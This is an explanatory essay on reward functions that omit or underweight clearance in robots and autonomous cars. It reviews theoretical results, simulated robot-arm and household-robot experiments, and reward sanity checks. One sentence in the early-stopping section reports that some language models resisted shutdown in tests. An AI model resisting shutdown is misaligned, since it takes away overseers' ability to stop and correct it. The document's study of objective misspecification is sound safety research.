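If clearance is the only attribute left out of a robot's utility function, Minimal Balance means that the best feasible way of driving keeps some clearance. This is easy to accept for a delivery robot passing a child, but false for a robot vacuum cleaner, which has to touch the skirting board to clean beside it.

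Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing attributes to people bargaining over a fixed budget. A good settlement would give something even to people who have no representative. The comparison suits clearance well, because the pedestrians who want it usually have no say in a delivery company's objective. It is weaker for attributes in general, since nobody is wronged if a worthless attribute gets nothing.

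*Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is now above its lower bound and every feasible state with that attribute at its bound is worse than the present one. If optimisation converges, it must then end in a state worse than today's. In Neth's example, Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where utility is 6, because no feasible state with $y=0$ has utility above 4.25. It fails at (2, 2), where utility is 4.

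For clearance, the argument has two premises. The first is that the agents on the pavement today keep some distance from people. The second is that losing all of that distance would be worse than the present situation, however much time the new agents saved. If both are true and the new agents optimise far enough, they will make things worse than they are today.

The second premise depends on how efficient today's agents are. Suppose a robot passes the pillar with half a metre of clearance on a 10.45-metre path. Giving up all its clearance would save at most 25 centimetres, and if people value the clearance more than that saving, Actual Balance holds. But if the robot keeps the same clearance and takes a 15-metre path, an optimised replacement could save 4.8 metres. People might reasonably prefer the replacement even though it touches the pillar. They would still do better with a robot that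 took the 10.45-metre path.

Neth measures this difference with two kinds of loss. *Ideal proxy loss* is the utility of the best feasible state minus the utility of the state that optimisation reaches, which is 2.40 in his example. *Actual proxy loss* is the utility of the starting state minus the utility of that same final state, which is 1.75 when the start is (3, 3) and −0.25 when it is (2, 2). A company that compares its new robots only with its old ones would see the actual proxy loss but could miss the ideal proxy loss.

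Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The first theorem shows that the agent ends with clearance at its lower bound, and the condition is that any such outcome is worse than today's situation. The condition is still useful because it specifies what a critic of the robot has to show. It also requires only a ranking of outcomes, so a pedestrian's peace of mind doesn't need a numerical value.

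### Attributes with too little weight

An agent may eliminate an attribute even if its utility function includes it. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study objectives that reward everything people care about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. In their example, an agent that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. They prove that every state in which no attribute can rise without another falling is the optimum of some objective of this kind. That includes whichever of these states people like least.

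In Neth's example, giving an attribute too little weight can have the same effect as leaving it out. If the objective is $x+0.05y$, the optimum is still (4.25, 0), as if $y$ had no weight. A weight of 0.5 is also wrong, but the optimum then has an intended utility of 6.47, close to the maximum of 6.64. At the pillar, a reward for clearance has no effect if a metre of clearance is worth less than 0.40 metres of path, because even the first centimetre would lengthen the path by more than that centimetre is worth.

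Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such bad objectives exist. They don't estimate how likely designers are to choose one.

### Modest targets

An agent that maximizes one thing has a reason to sacrifice everything else. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, asked whether a modest target would avoid this. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 15 widgets seems to have less reason to take over the factory than one whose goal is to make as many as it can.

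His answer was that an uncertain world brings the extremes back. Suppose a delivery robot should arrive after exactly 60 seconds and loses points for the square of its error. If $T$ is its arrival time, its expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-(T-60)^2\right]=-\operatorname{Var}(T)-\left(\mathbb{E}[T]-60\right)^2$$

The robot can make the second term zero by driving at a relaxed pace that takes 60 seconds on average. But the first term penalises variation, so with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, this plan scores −25. The robot could instead squeeze past everyone, get close to the door in about 40 seconds, wait there and cover the last metre at the right moment. If that reduces the standard deviation to 1 second, the score rises to −1, which gives the robot a reason to rush even though the utility function doesn't reward speed.

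The strength of this pressure depends on the target. Suppose the robot only has to arrive within 60 seconds, and its travel time is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. If it takes 50 seconds on average, it is late 2.3% of the time, and saving one more second reduces that to 1.4%. If it takes 40 seconds on average, it is late only about once in 30,000 trips, so saving more time gains it almost nothing. A generous deadline therefore removes most of the reason to pass closer to obstacles, but it doesn't create a reason to stay clear of them. A robot that is indifferent between two routes may still take the one with less clearance.

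Cross and colleagues also suggest limiting optimisation with a *quantilizer*, a design proposed by Taylor. It picks an action from the best-scoring fraction, such as the top tenth, instead of taking the best one. How much this helps depends on the actions it chooses from. If the possible paths past the pillar have clearances spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre, the shortest tenth all pass within 10 centimetres of it. If the robot chooses only among paths that people have walked, and nobody walked closer than 30 centimetres, it will stay at least that far away.

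### Revising the objective and stopping early

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an incomplete objective can be safe if the agent keeps every omitted attribute at its present value. Any increase in the score is then a real improvement, provided the objective values the remaining attributes as people do. A delivery robot would have to preserve its current clearance from obstacles, and also the current noise level, wheelchair access and everything else that people care about but nobody has listed.

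They also consider letting people revise the objective as the world changes. To decide what it should reward, they use an attribute's *sensitivity*:

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

This is roughly how much utility people gain for each unit of the resource spent on attribute $i$. When Neth's optimiser reaches (4, 2), a unit of the resource adds four times as much utility if it is spent on $y$ rather than $x$. The designers should therefore stop rewarding $x$ and start rewarding $y$. At the best state, both sensitivities are equal, so the designers have no reason to change the rewards.

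This works only if the robot doesn't lower omitted attributes for no purpose, which *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to their paper, states as an assumption. Otherwise, the robot could destroy a great deal of $y$ for a tiny gain in $x$ before anyone had time to react, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss would be to switch it off at once. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with how often people revise its objective, and it must not interfere with their revisions.

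Neth's main objection is that designers would have to measure every attribute and know how much people value it to calculate sensitivities, but they used an incomplete objective because they couldn't do that. This is a serious problem for happiness or beauty, but much less so for clearance, which a robot's sensors can record on every run. A company that leaves clearance out has usually done so by choice or oversight. The objection still applies to the things that make clearance valuable, such as whether a pedestrian felt frightened or had room to step forward.

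Neth's own suggestion, "chill optimization", requires less information, because people need to know only whether the intended utility is rising or falling. They let the agent optimise, stop it when that utility starts to fall, and look for a better objective. In his example, stopping in time gives a utility of 6.58. People who don't notice the decline until $y$ has fallen to 2 have lost the whole gain, and those who wait until $y$ reaches 1 are worse off than when they started.

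Neth admits that such a decline may be hard to notice, because the effects can be delayed or have other causes. Collisions are therefore a poor warning signal. Suppose a robot with a sideways error of 10 centimetres gradually reduces its safety margin from 43 centimetres to 37. It will collide about 11 times as often, but still only once in 9,900 passes, so it could drive for months before anyone noticed. Measuring its clearance could reveal the change within a few dozen passes. Early stopping also requires an agent that lets people switch it off. That is easy to arrange for a delivery robot with a physical switch, but Neth notes that some language models have resisted shutdown in tests, although it is unclear how much of this was role-play.

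### When omission is harmless

Leaving clearance out does no harm if the agent gains nothing by reducing it. A robot in a wide, empty hall has no reason to approach the walls. But this depends on the layout of the hall as well as the objective. If a display stand is added in the middle, the robot could gain by passing close to it.

Omission is also harmless if more of the attribute would mean giving up something worth more. Neth gives an example in which $x+y$ can be at most 5 and the intended utility is $x+2y$. An objective that rewards only $y$ drives $x$ to zero. People would have chosen the same outcome, because at the limit each unit of $x$ replaces a unit of $y$, which is worth twice as much.

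A high enough lower bound can protect people too. The service robot in *TASC* fails its run if it comes within 20 centimetres of a wall, so an optimiser that avoids failure has to keep the robot at least that far away. The limit needed depends on what the clearance is for, and one that works for walls may be far too small for people.

In other cases, an attribute that the objective includes happens to protect the omitted one, but this is harder to rely on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even if a measure correlates positively with what people want, maximising the measure may not maximise what they want. Suppose that drivers who brake gently also tend to leave cyclists more room. A company might reward its cars for gentle braking and expect them to leave more room too. But a car can brake very gently and still pass a cyclist at 5 centimetres, and an optimiser will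 do so if that route is faster.

A penalty for collisions protects clearance more directly, but the protection shrinks as the robot's steering improves.

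## Experiments with and without a clearance term

Researchers can test whether an agent gives up clearance that its objective ignores by training the same agent twice and changing only the objective. Corsi, Farinelli and Camponogara (2024) made an early comparison of this kind in *Aquatic Navigation*. They trained a simulated underwater vehicle to find its way through caves while currents pushed it off course. At each step, the vehicle could earn up to 0.03 points for progress towards the exit, but lost 0.01 for the time and another 0.01 if it hit the rock. A second version of the reward added a penalty, based on the vehicle's 28 distance sensors, that grew as the rock got closer, up to 0.6 points per step.

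In the hardest test cave, the second reward led to fewer collisions and a larger average distance from the walls, but it didn't eliminate unsafe behaviour. The comparison is weak because the first reward penalised a collision no more than one extra time step. A larger collision penalty might have worked just as well, and Corsi and colleagues report no run in which they changed only that penalty.

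### A robot arm and two pillars

Hao ran a more careful comparison with a simulated robot arm that must reach past two upright pillars. The straight line to the goal always runs through at least one of them. Each pillar has a radius of 3 centimetres and drifts at random by up to 1.5 centimetres either side of its usual position. The policy receives the arm tip's position and velocity and the goal's position, but no information about the pillars. It can still learn roughly where they are, because their usual positions never change.

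The two main groups of policies earn 5 points for arriving, and lose points for delay, for distance from the goal and for each step inside a pillar. One group also has a clearance term. If the clearance $c$ from a pillar is less than 8 centimetres, the arm loses this many points per step:

$$1.5\left(\frac{8-\max(c,0)}{8}\right)^2$$

The penalty is 1.5 points at the pillar's surface, 0.38 at 4 centimetres away and 0.09 at 6. Because the penalty starts before contact, the arm can learn that it is getting too close without hitting anything.

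Hao trained 30 policies in each group, each from a different random start, and tested every policy on 50 goals. The expected minimum clearance was 47.9 millimetres with the clearance term and 9.6 millimetres without it. The gap between the pillars is 64 millimetres wide, so a path through its middle has a clearance of only about 32 millimetres. The arms with the clearance term must therefore often have gone round both pillars instead of between them.

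Hao then made the pillars wider without retraining the arm. "Safe success" in the table means reaching the goal without touching a pillar:

| Pillar radius | Expected minimum clearance with the term | Safe success with the term | Expected minimum clearance without it | Safe success without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 cm (as in training) | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 9.6 mm | 92.5% |
| 3.5 cm | 42.9 mm | 94.3% | 4.6 mm | 69.3% |
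| 4.0 cm | 37.9 mm | 94.3% | −0.4 mm | 32.9% |
| 4.5 cm | 32.9 mm | 94.3% | −5.4 mm | 22.8% |
| 5.0 cm | 27.9 mm | 93.5% | −10.4 mm | 17.2% |
| 5.5 cm | 22.9 mm | 89.4% | −15.4 mm | 9.5% |

The policy cannot detect that the pillars are wider, so the arm follows the same paths as before, and each extra millimetre of radius removes a millimetre of clearance. The clearance term therefore taught the arm to keep a fixed distance, not to adapt to wider pillars, and that distance happened to be larger than the 25 millimetres by which Hao widened them.

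Here too, policies with positive average clearance still collided in some runs. At a radius of 3.5 centimetres, the policies without the clearance term had a positive expected minimum clearance but collided in 30% of runs. At 5.5 centimetres, the policies with the term had an average clearance of almost 23 millimetres and collided in 5.3% of runs.

The reward with the clearance term also penalises rising above the pillars, so Hao trained another group with the height penalty but no clearance term. It did no better with wider pillars than the group with neither. A further group kept the clearance term but lost a small reward for progress towards the goal, and its results barely changed. The clearance term itself therefore seems to cause the wider berth.

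### Why the training test missed the difference

With the pillars at their original size, the two groups' safe success rates differed by 1.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.44$). A clearance of 9.6 millimetres is usually enough if the pillars are exactly as wide as in training.

A collision and a missed goal also count equally as failures in the safe success rate. The policies without the clearance term reached almost every goal but collided in about 6.5% of runs. Those with the term never collided but missed 5.7% of the goals, mostly at the far edge of the area, for reasons that Hao did not establish. The two groups therefore have similar safe success rates. But if a collision is at least as bad as a missed goal, the policies with the clearance term are better even on this test.

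Policies trained with the clearance term also stopped colliding earlier in training. Half had stopped by the first check, after 15,000 steps, and all 30 had stopped before training ended at 150,000. Without the term, the median policy took about 127,500 steps to stop colliding, and nine policies were still colliding at the end.

### Raising the collision penalty instead

Without the clearance term, the arm lost only 0.2 points per step for passing through a pillar. The term deducts its full 1.5 points anywhere inside a pillar, which raises the total penalty for contact to at least 1.7 points per step. The arm may have kept its distance only because the penalty for contact was larger.

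Hao's next experiment makes this unlikely. It left out the clearance term and raised the collision penalty to 5 and then 10 points, which are 25 and 50 times the original:

| Reward | Collision penalty per step | Expected minimum clearance | Safe success, widest pillars | Policies with at least 50% safe success there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clearance term | 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 9.5% | 1 of 30 |
| No clearance term | 5 | 9.9 mm | 8.8% | 1 of 10 |
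| No clearance term | 10 | 17.3 mm | 18.0% | 2 of 10 |
| Clearance term | 0.2 | 47.9 mm | 89.4% | 30 of 30 |

Both penalties are well above 1.7 points, but neither reliably produced a safety margin. This fits the earlier single-pillar calculation, in which much larger penalties added only a little clearance. Hao did not test penalties above 10, so a larger one might work better.

The penalty of 10 reduced collisions with the original pillars from 6.5% of runs to 1.0%, but safe success fell to 55.6% when the radius grew by one centimetre. A team that tested only the original pillars might have thought the problem was almost solved.

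A clearance term also needs the right weight. Hao trained 10 policies with half the original weight. Their expected minimum clearance was 25 millimetres, and they collided with the widest pillars in 43% of runs. Doubling the weight increased the clearance to 68 millimetres and nearly eliminated collisions, but three of the 10 policies never learned to reach the goal.

### Visible pillars and other learning algorithms

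To test whether the policy had passed so close to the pillars because they were hidden from it, Hao trained 20 more policies for each reward and gave them the pillars' positions and the arm's clearance from each one. Policies trained without the clearance term still collided in 13.5% of runs with the original pillars and 83.1% with the widest, so the information alone didn't make them keep clear. Those trained with the term collided in at most 1.2% of runs at any width. Hao suggests, but did not test, that passing through a pillar lowered the reward too little to make going round it worthwhile.

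The main experiment used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. Hao repeated it with two others, soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, and trained 20 policies per group:

| Algorithm | Clearance term | Expected minimum clearance | Safe success, original pillars | Safe success, widest pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| PPO | No | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
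| SAC | Yes | 54.0 mm | 85.5% | 85.1% |
| SAC | No | 7.8 mm | 99.2% | 2.9% |
| TD3 | Yes | 64.3 mm | 88.7% | 85.5% |
| TD3 | No | 8.3 mm | 100% | 5.1% |

With SAC and TD3, the policies without the clearance term did better on the original pillars. A developer who chose policies by that test would have picked the ones that failed almost every time with the widest pillars. The difference on the original pillars came mainly from two policies per algorithm that had the clearance term and rarely reached the goal, so the term made learning less reliable with these algorithms. Two other TD3 policies with the term also failed at first, but Hao retrained them with more frequent updates, so the published figures slightly understate the problem for TD3.

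### What the extra clearance cost, and the limits of the test

With PPO, the clearance term lengthened the arm's average path from 48 to 57 centimetres, about 19%. Hao also tested a conventional controller that reads the pillars' positions and widths and steers away from them. It never collided, reached 90% of the goals at every width, and kept about 49 millimetres of clearance even from the widest pillars. But its paths were 122 to 146 centimetres long, more than twice the length of the learned ones.

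The results come from one simulated task with one layout. If the pillars moved between runs, a policy without information about them would have no way to avoid them. The simulation also measures clearance only from a single point at the arm's tip. If the centre of a real gripper several centimetres wide passed 9.6 millimetres from a pillar's surface, the gripper would hit the pillar.

Hao acknowledges that the low collision penalty may exaggerate the failures with wide pillars, because passing through a pillar reduced the arm's utility only slightly. When the pillars were hidden, the arm took the same path whatever their width, so it can't have chosen to pass through the wider ones. In that case the low penalty can only have mattered during training, when the arm may have learned from it to pass too close to the original pillars. The experiments with higher penalties suggest that this explains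 only part of the difference.

Hao let the arm continue after a collision, although ending the run on contact would have been more realistic. In preliminary runs that ended on contact, the policies without the clearance term collided every time during training, so the experiment would have compared a policy that had learned the task with one that hadn't.

### Asking household robots to keep their distance

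Many newer robots use general-purpose AI models that accept instructions in ordinary language, so a developer can ask for clearance without changing a reward. In *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, Bae, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how such robots behave in simulated kitchens. They combined five layouts, seven routes and 18 obstacles into 625 journeys. The obstacles were living things such as babies and dogs, fragile objects such as vases, or robust ones such as cardboard boxes. Only the obstacle changed on each route, so they could check whether the robot took more care around a baby than around a box.

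In one design, a vision-language model writes a short program for each journey a robot makes. For every obstacle, the program can set a clearance of up to 80 centimetres, a speed between zero and twice normal, and the distance at which that speed applies. By default, the robot adds no clearance and drives at its normal speed. Omitting the clearance setting can therefore have much the same effect as leaving clearance out of a reward.

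In a second design, the model repeatedly picks the robot's next destination from points marked on an image. In a third, a model trained on robot demonstrations outputs the movements directly. Bae and colleagues scored the robots' caution from −1 to 1, combining minimum clearance with speed and smoothness near the obstacle. A robot scores 1 if it is always most careful around living things and least careful around robust objects, and about 0 if it ignores the difference.

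| Design | Journeys that reached the goal | Share of those without a collision | Caution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes a program | 52.5–99.7% | 94.9–99.5% | 0.17 to 0.49 |
| Model picks points | 47.8–96.2% | 77.8–89.5% | −0.14 to 0.13 |
| Model outputs movements | 28.1–69.2% | 40.6–57.8% | −0.60 to −0.26 |

The ranges cover eight models for each of the first two designs and four for the third. The negative scores in the last row are unreliable because they cover only the few journeys that all four models completed without a collision. The same models scored close to zero over all journeys.

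The programs avoided collisions well and kept 16 to 25 centimetres further from fragile objects than from robust ones. But they passed living things 4 to 11 centimetres closer than fragile objects, when they should have given living things more room. Size may explain part of this, since a person takes up more of a kitchen than a vase and leaves less room to pass.

### What the safety prompts changed

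Bae and colleagues then added safety guidance to the prompts of Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models that wrote programs. Combined guidance about individual obstacles and collision risk raised its caution score from 0.38 to 0.51, while the share of journeys it completed without a collision stayed at about 98%. In kitchens with the same layouts but different colours and materials, however, the same guidance reduced that share from 99.0% to 88.6%. Each figure comes from a single set of 625 journeys, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a prompt that works in one kitchen may do harm in another.

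The model seemed able to identify which obstacles needed more care. When the researchers asked it only for clearances and speeds, its answers scored 0.98 for caution. When it wrote a whole program, the values it chose for them scored 0.45. Asking for the values separately and inserting them into the program raised their score to 0.97, but the robot's movements still scored only 0.39.

The programs' settings explain part of this gap. One program set a clearance of 50 centimetres around a crawling baby and set the robot to slow down within 30 centimetres of her. The robot stayed at least 50 centimetres away, so it never slowed down. When the model had to choose the clearance first and the slow zone afterwards, the caution score rose to 0.58. Even then, the slow zone was large enough to matter in only 59% of journeys, and the share completed without a collision fell from 98.6% to 95.7%.

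Prompting did even less for π0.5-OpenTau, a model that outputs movements directly:

| Instruction | Reached the goal | Reached it without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Destination only | 70.9% | 38.7% |
| Also to avoid obstacles | 71.0% | 37.9% |
| Also names the obstacle to avoid | 68.0% | 38.2% |
| Names the obstacle and urges great care | 65.9% | 35.7% |
| Names the obstacle and says to slow down and keep distance | 67.0% | 34.7% |

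The drop of 4 percentage points between the first and last rows could be due to chance, but there is no sign that asking for distance helped. The caution score stayed near zero throughout.

Letting a second model choose among four candidate movements prevented collisions more effectively. It increased the share of journeys completed without a collision from 37.9% to 44.6%, although the caution score fell. The candidate paths were typically only about 10 centimetres apart, so there may often have been no cautious path to choose.

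These experiments show that asking a robot to keep clear of obstacles may have little effect on its movements, even if its underlying model can identify which obstacles need more care. Unlike Hao's experiments, they don't isolate a clearance term, because the researchers never retrained a model with a different reward.

### Distance that no one rewarded

Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, reported results that seem to support the opposite conclusion. They trained groups of simulated cars to drive to their destinations without rewarding them for keeping their distance. A car gained 1 point for arriving and lost 1 for hitting something or leaving the road, which also ended its run. It lost smaller amounts for abrupt changes in its actions and for every step it spent away from its destination. Its distance sensor had a range of 50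 metres, and in some experiments the researchers made a share of the readings fail at random.

The cars kept what the researchers call a safe distance 98.45% of the time. But this isn't the distance that a car needs to stop. It is the distance it needs to slow down to the speed of the car in front:

$$d=\frac{(v_r-v_f)^2}{2b}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $b$ is the hardest braking available. Suppose a car is driving at 15 m/s behind one at 13 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². The formula requires a gap of 33 centimetres, but the car would need almost 19 metres to stop. If both cars drive at the same speed, the required distance is zero, so two cars travelling almost bumper to bumper would pass the test.

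Human drivers in real recordings passed the same test 99.56% of the time. The simulated cars failed it about three and a half times as often as people did, although both failure rates are small.

The results with pedestrians are better evidence that a collision-only objective can produce a useful safety margin, at least in a simulation where the pedestrians walk at a constant speed. Pal and colleagues added a crossing with up to 10 pedestrians and again penalised only collisions. Most cars stayed more than 6 metres from the pedestrians, and most kept enough distance to stop completely.

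One likely reason the cars kept their distance is that the other cars were moving and hard to predict, so a small gap risked a collision. Pal and colleagues attribute the distance to the number of cars they trained together. Both cars lost a point when they collided, and the training maximised the total reward of all the cars, so harm to other cars counted as well as harm to the car itself. A delivery company's objective may leave out harm to others.

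Noisy sensing may have contributed. When the researchers made more of the sensor readings fail, the cars slowed earlier before junctions and obeyed traffic lights more often. They also kept to lanes more consistently, until so many readings failed that training worked poorly. The researchers did not test how noise affected the distance between cars, but they write that cars with exact information about the map and one another drive aggressively. This fits the argument that an agent that keeps a margin only to avoid collisions will keep a smaller one as its errors get smaller.

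Hao's pillars also moved, yet the arm kept little clearance without a term for it. One difference is that the pillars drifted only slightly, with a standard deviation of about 6 millimetres halfway through a typical reach of 10 steps. Another is that the arm could pass through a pillar and still collect its reward for reaching the goal, while a collision ended a car's run. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show which of these mattered more. Pal and colleagues also trained no cars with a clearance term, so their results can't show how much more room such cars would have left.

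## How to find out that an objective or a score ignores clearance

With the pillars at their original size, Hao's two groups of robot arms looked about equally safe, and the difference became clear only with wider pillars. A team can look for this kind of problem earlier by feeding invented trajectories into an objective before training anything, and by disturbing a trained agent and measuring how much clearance it leaves.

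### Scoring a close pass against a wide one

The first test needs only the formula. The tester writes down two trajectories with the same start, finish and duration, one passing a person at 10 centimetres and the other at 1 metre. If both get the same score, the objective ignores clearance at those distances. The tester then makes the wide pass take slightly longer, as it usually would. If the close pass now scores better, the objective gives the extra 90 centimetres of clearance less weight than the added time.

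Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined the rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023). The appendices to an earlier version (2021) set out ten of them in full. One of these, by Isele and colleagues, trains a car to cross junctions. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds and 10 points for a collision, and gains 1 point for getting across. If it crosses in 4 seconds without a collision, it scores 0.80, whether it passes a cyclist at 10 centimetres or at 1 metre. If the wider pass takes another 0.2 seconds, it scores 0.79, which is less than the closer pass.

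Scoring the same pass at a dozen distances from the obstacle gives a curve, and clearance has no effect on the score wherever the curve is flat. Two distances aren't enough, because a clearance term may apply over only part of the range, as it does in the H2INT reward.

The test can also expose a faulty clearance term. Another of the ten rewards, by Wang and colleagues, is based on the distance to the closest vehicle within 20 metres. At every step of the planned path, it adds 0.02 points for each metre between the two cars along the road and 0.1 for each metre sideways. If no vehicle is that close, it uses 20 metres along the road and 3.5 metres sideways, which gives 0.75 points. But a car 18 metres ahead and 7 metres to the side gives 1.06 points, so the reward is higher with that car on the road than with the road empty.

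Even if two contact-free trajectories get the same score, a trained agent may keep a margin to avoid predicted collisions. To account for this, the tester can run each pass many times with realistic steering errors and compare the average scores. If the errors in the junction example have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the pass at 10 centimetres ends in a collision 16% of the time, which lowers its average score by about 1.7 points and puts it well below the wide pass. With a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the close pass almost never ends in a collision and again scores 0.01 higher than the wide pass.

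### Comparing a crash with staying parked

The distance a collision-only agent keeps depends partly on how heavily its objective penalises collisions. Knox and colleagues test that penalty by comparing two trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the second, but seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison scored the crash higher. One of the seven comes from a racing game, where a crash matters less.

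A reward that passes this test may still tolerate far too many crashes. The next step adds a third trip, in which the car arrives safely, and looks for the success rate $p$ at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{arrives})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crashes})$$

Here $G$ is the total reward for a trip. In the junction example, a car that stays parked for the full 20 seconds scores −1, one that arrives scores 0.8, and one that crashes halfway scores −10.1. Solving for $p$ gives 9.1/10.9, or about 83.5%, which is roughly five safe crossings per crash. Knox and colleagues estimate that a crossing is about 20 metres long. Driving therefore has a higher expected reward than staying parked as long as the car covers more than about 110 metres per collision.

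| Reward | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives | Distance per collision at which driving and parking tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
| Driving through a crowd (LeTS-Drive) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 1.02 km |
| Driving through a simulated town (CARLA) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None, since even a certain crash beats parking |

(The earlier version prints −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but both the reward formula and the published result of 1.02 km imply about −2,342.)

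The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre, so the car has earned 500 points by the time it crashes. As Knox and colleagues describe the formula, total damage to the car then subtracts 0.00002 points, the same as 0.02 millimetres of progress. The exact figure hardly matters, because parking would score higher only if the penalty exceeded 500 points.

LeTS-Drive was the strictest of the nine, yet a car could meet its standard while crashing 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The human crash rate is a rough estimate, based on police-reported collisions, which leave out many minor ones, and a separate estimate that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37. Neither weakness could plausibly account for a factor of 2,000. The junction reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 points, instead of 10, to require driving even as safe as the drunk teenager's.

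The result also depends on the score for staying parked. If the junction car had 60 seconds instead of 20, staying parked would score −3, and driving would score higher than that if the car averaged more than 47 metres between collisions. A tester should therefore repeat the calculation with every time limit used in training.

A huge penalty could keep an untrained agent from learning to drive at all. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches the value that defines good driving.

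An objective can pass this test and still ignore clearance. Even with a penalty of 180,000 points, the junction reward would score a contact-free pass at 10 centimetres the same as one at a metre.

### The eight checks and the missing attributes

Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks for reward functions, including these two comparisons. They treat failure on the first five as a flaw and failure on the last three as a warning.

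| Check | Sign of trouble | Result of the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of a result | 13 of 19 publications used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference orderings | The reward ranks two trips differently from people | 7 of 9 preferred the crash to parking |
| Indifference points | The reward accepts too much risk | 9 of 9 accepted more than the drunk teenager's |
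| Learnable loopholes | The agent earns reward for unwanted behaviour | No catastrophic case; a racing car clung to the centre of the track |
| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out something people want | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same result twice | No count given |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the agent behaves well | 8 of 8 whose authors described their method |
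| Incomplete description | The publication omits the reward, discount factor, time step or rule for ending a run | 9 of 10 |

The check for loopholes resembles the test with two passes. The tester takes a run in which the agent misbehaved, removes the misbehaviour with as few changes as possible, and scores both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably encourages the misbehaviour.

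Checking for missing attributes requires a list of what a good drive should achieve. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. They admit that their judgements were subjective, because nobody has defined these attributes mathematically. For example, a penalty for acceleration partly covers passengers' comfort, but not their fear when a car brakes later than a person would, even if it does so safely.

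Clearance isn't on the list. Frightening a pedestrian would count as an effect on the world outside, but a tester who wrote only "collisions" under that heading would miss that effect. Of the ten rewards in the appendices, only Wang and colleagues' includes distance to other road users, and it covers only vehicles.

The first check could even lead a designer to remove a clearance term. Knox and colleagues classify a reward for greater distance from other vehicles as shaping, because keeping distance is a way to drive well, not a result people want for its own sake. The reward that is higher with another car present than on an empty road shows why they are wary. But their argument is weaker for distance from people, who may suffer from a close pass even without contact. In that case, distance is a proxy for a result that belongs on the list.

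### Driving rewards since the survey

The publications in that survey are several years old, but the basic form of driving rewards has changed little. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that current systems still typically add up weighted terms for attributes such as safety, efficiency and comfort. It advises designers to include only necessary attributes, because too many terms are hard to tune and can give the agent conflicting signals. The advice is reasonable, but a designer who follows it could easily drop clearance, reasoning that the reward already penalises collisions.

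A reward term called "safety" may or may not include clearance. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) describes the safety part of a driving reward as encouraging the agent to avoid collisions. In *Mining the Long Tail* (2025), the safety term penalises closeness to other road users. The penalty grows with the square of the shortfall below a safe margin, so a plot of score against distance would be flat beyond that margin.

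*Dynamic Residual Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Safety-Critical Scenarios Decision-Making* (2025) uses a collision penalty and a separate term for the distance to the road user in front. A tester who tried only a cyclist ahead of the car would find that the clearance term works, but the term might not change at all when the cyclist is beside the car. The pairs of trajectories should therefore include people on every side.

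### Disturbing the trained agent

An agent's behaviour can differ from what its objective suggests, so the behaviour needs testing too. In a stress test, the tester makes the task gradually harder, counts collisions at each step, and plots them against the size of the change.

Suppose one robot aims to pass a pillar at 43 centimetres and another at 80, and both have a sideways error with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Neither is likely to hit the pillar in an ordinary test. The results separate once the tester enlarges the pillar without telling the robots:

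| Growth on the robot's side | Collisions, robot aiming for 43 cm | Collisions, robot aiming for 80 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 10 cm | 0.05% | under 0.001% |
| 20 cm | 1.1% | under 0.001% |
| 30 cm | 9.7% | under 0.001% |
| 40 cm | 38% | 0.003% |

The curve starts flat for a robot that keeps a safety margin, while a robot that passes very close to obstacles starts colliding almost at once. The tester should also plot how often the robot reaches its goal, since a robot can avoid collisions by not moving.

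If the robot can't detect that a pillar has grown, its path stays the same, so it will hit a pillar that has grown by 20 centimetres in exactly those runs where its minimum clearance was below 20 centimetres. The tester can therefore calculate the collision rate for any amount of growth from the recorded clearances, without new runs. If the robot can see the larger pillar, new runs are necessary because it may move over, and the test then measures how well it adapts.

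Adding error to the robot's estimate of its own position is another way to test the margin. If the added error is independent and has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, it combines with the existing 10 to give a standard deviation of about 22. The first robot then collides in 2.7% of passes and the second in 0.02%.

A tester can check how much clearance a robot leaves in front of it by delaying its reactions. A robot moving at 1 m/s that normally stops 5 centimetres short of a person will hit her if it reacts more than 0.05 seconds later than usual. At 2 m/s, it will hit her if the delay is more than 0.025 seconds.

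### Removing the pedestrian from the picture

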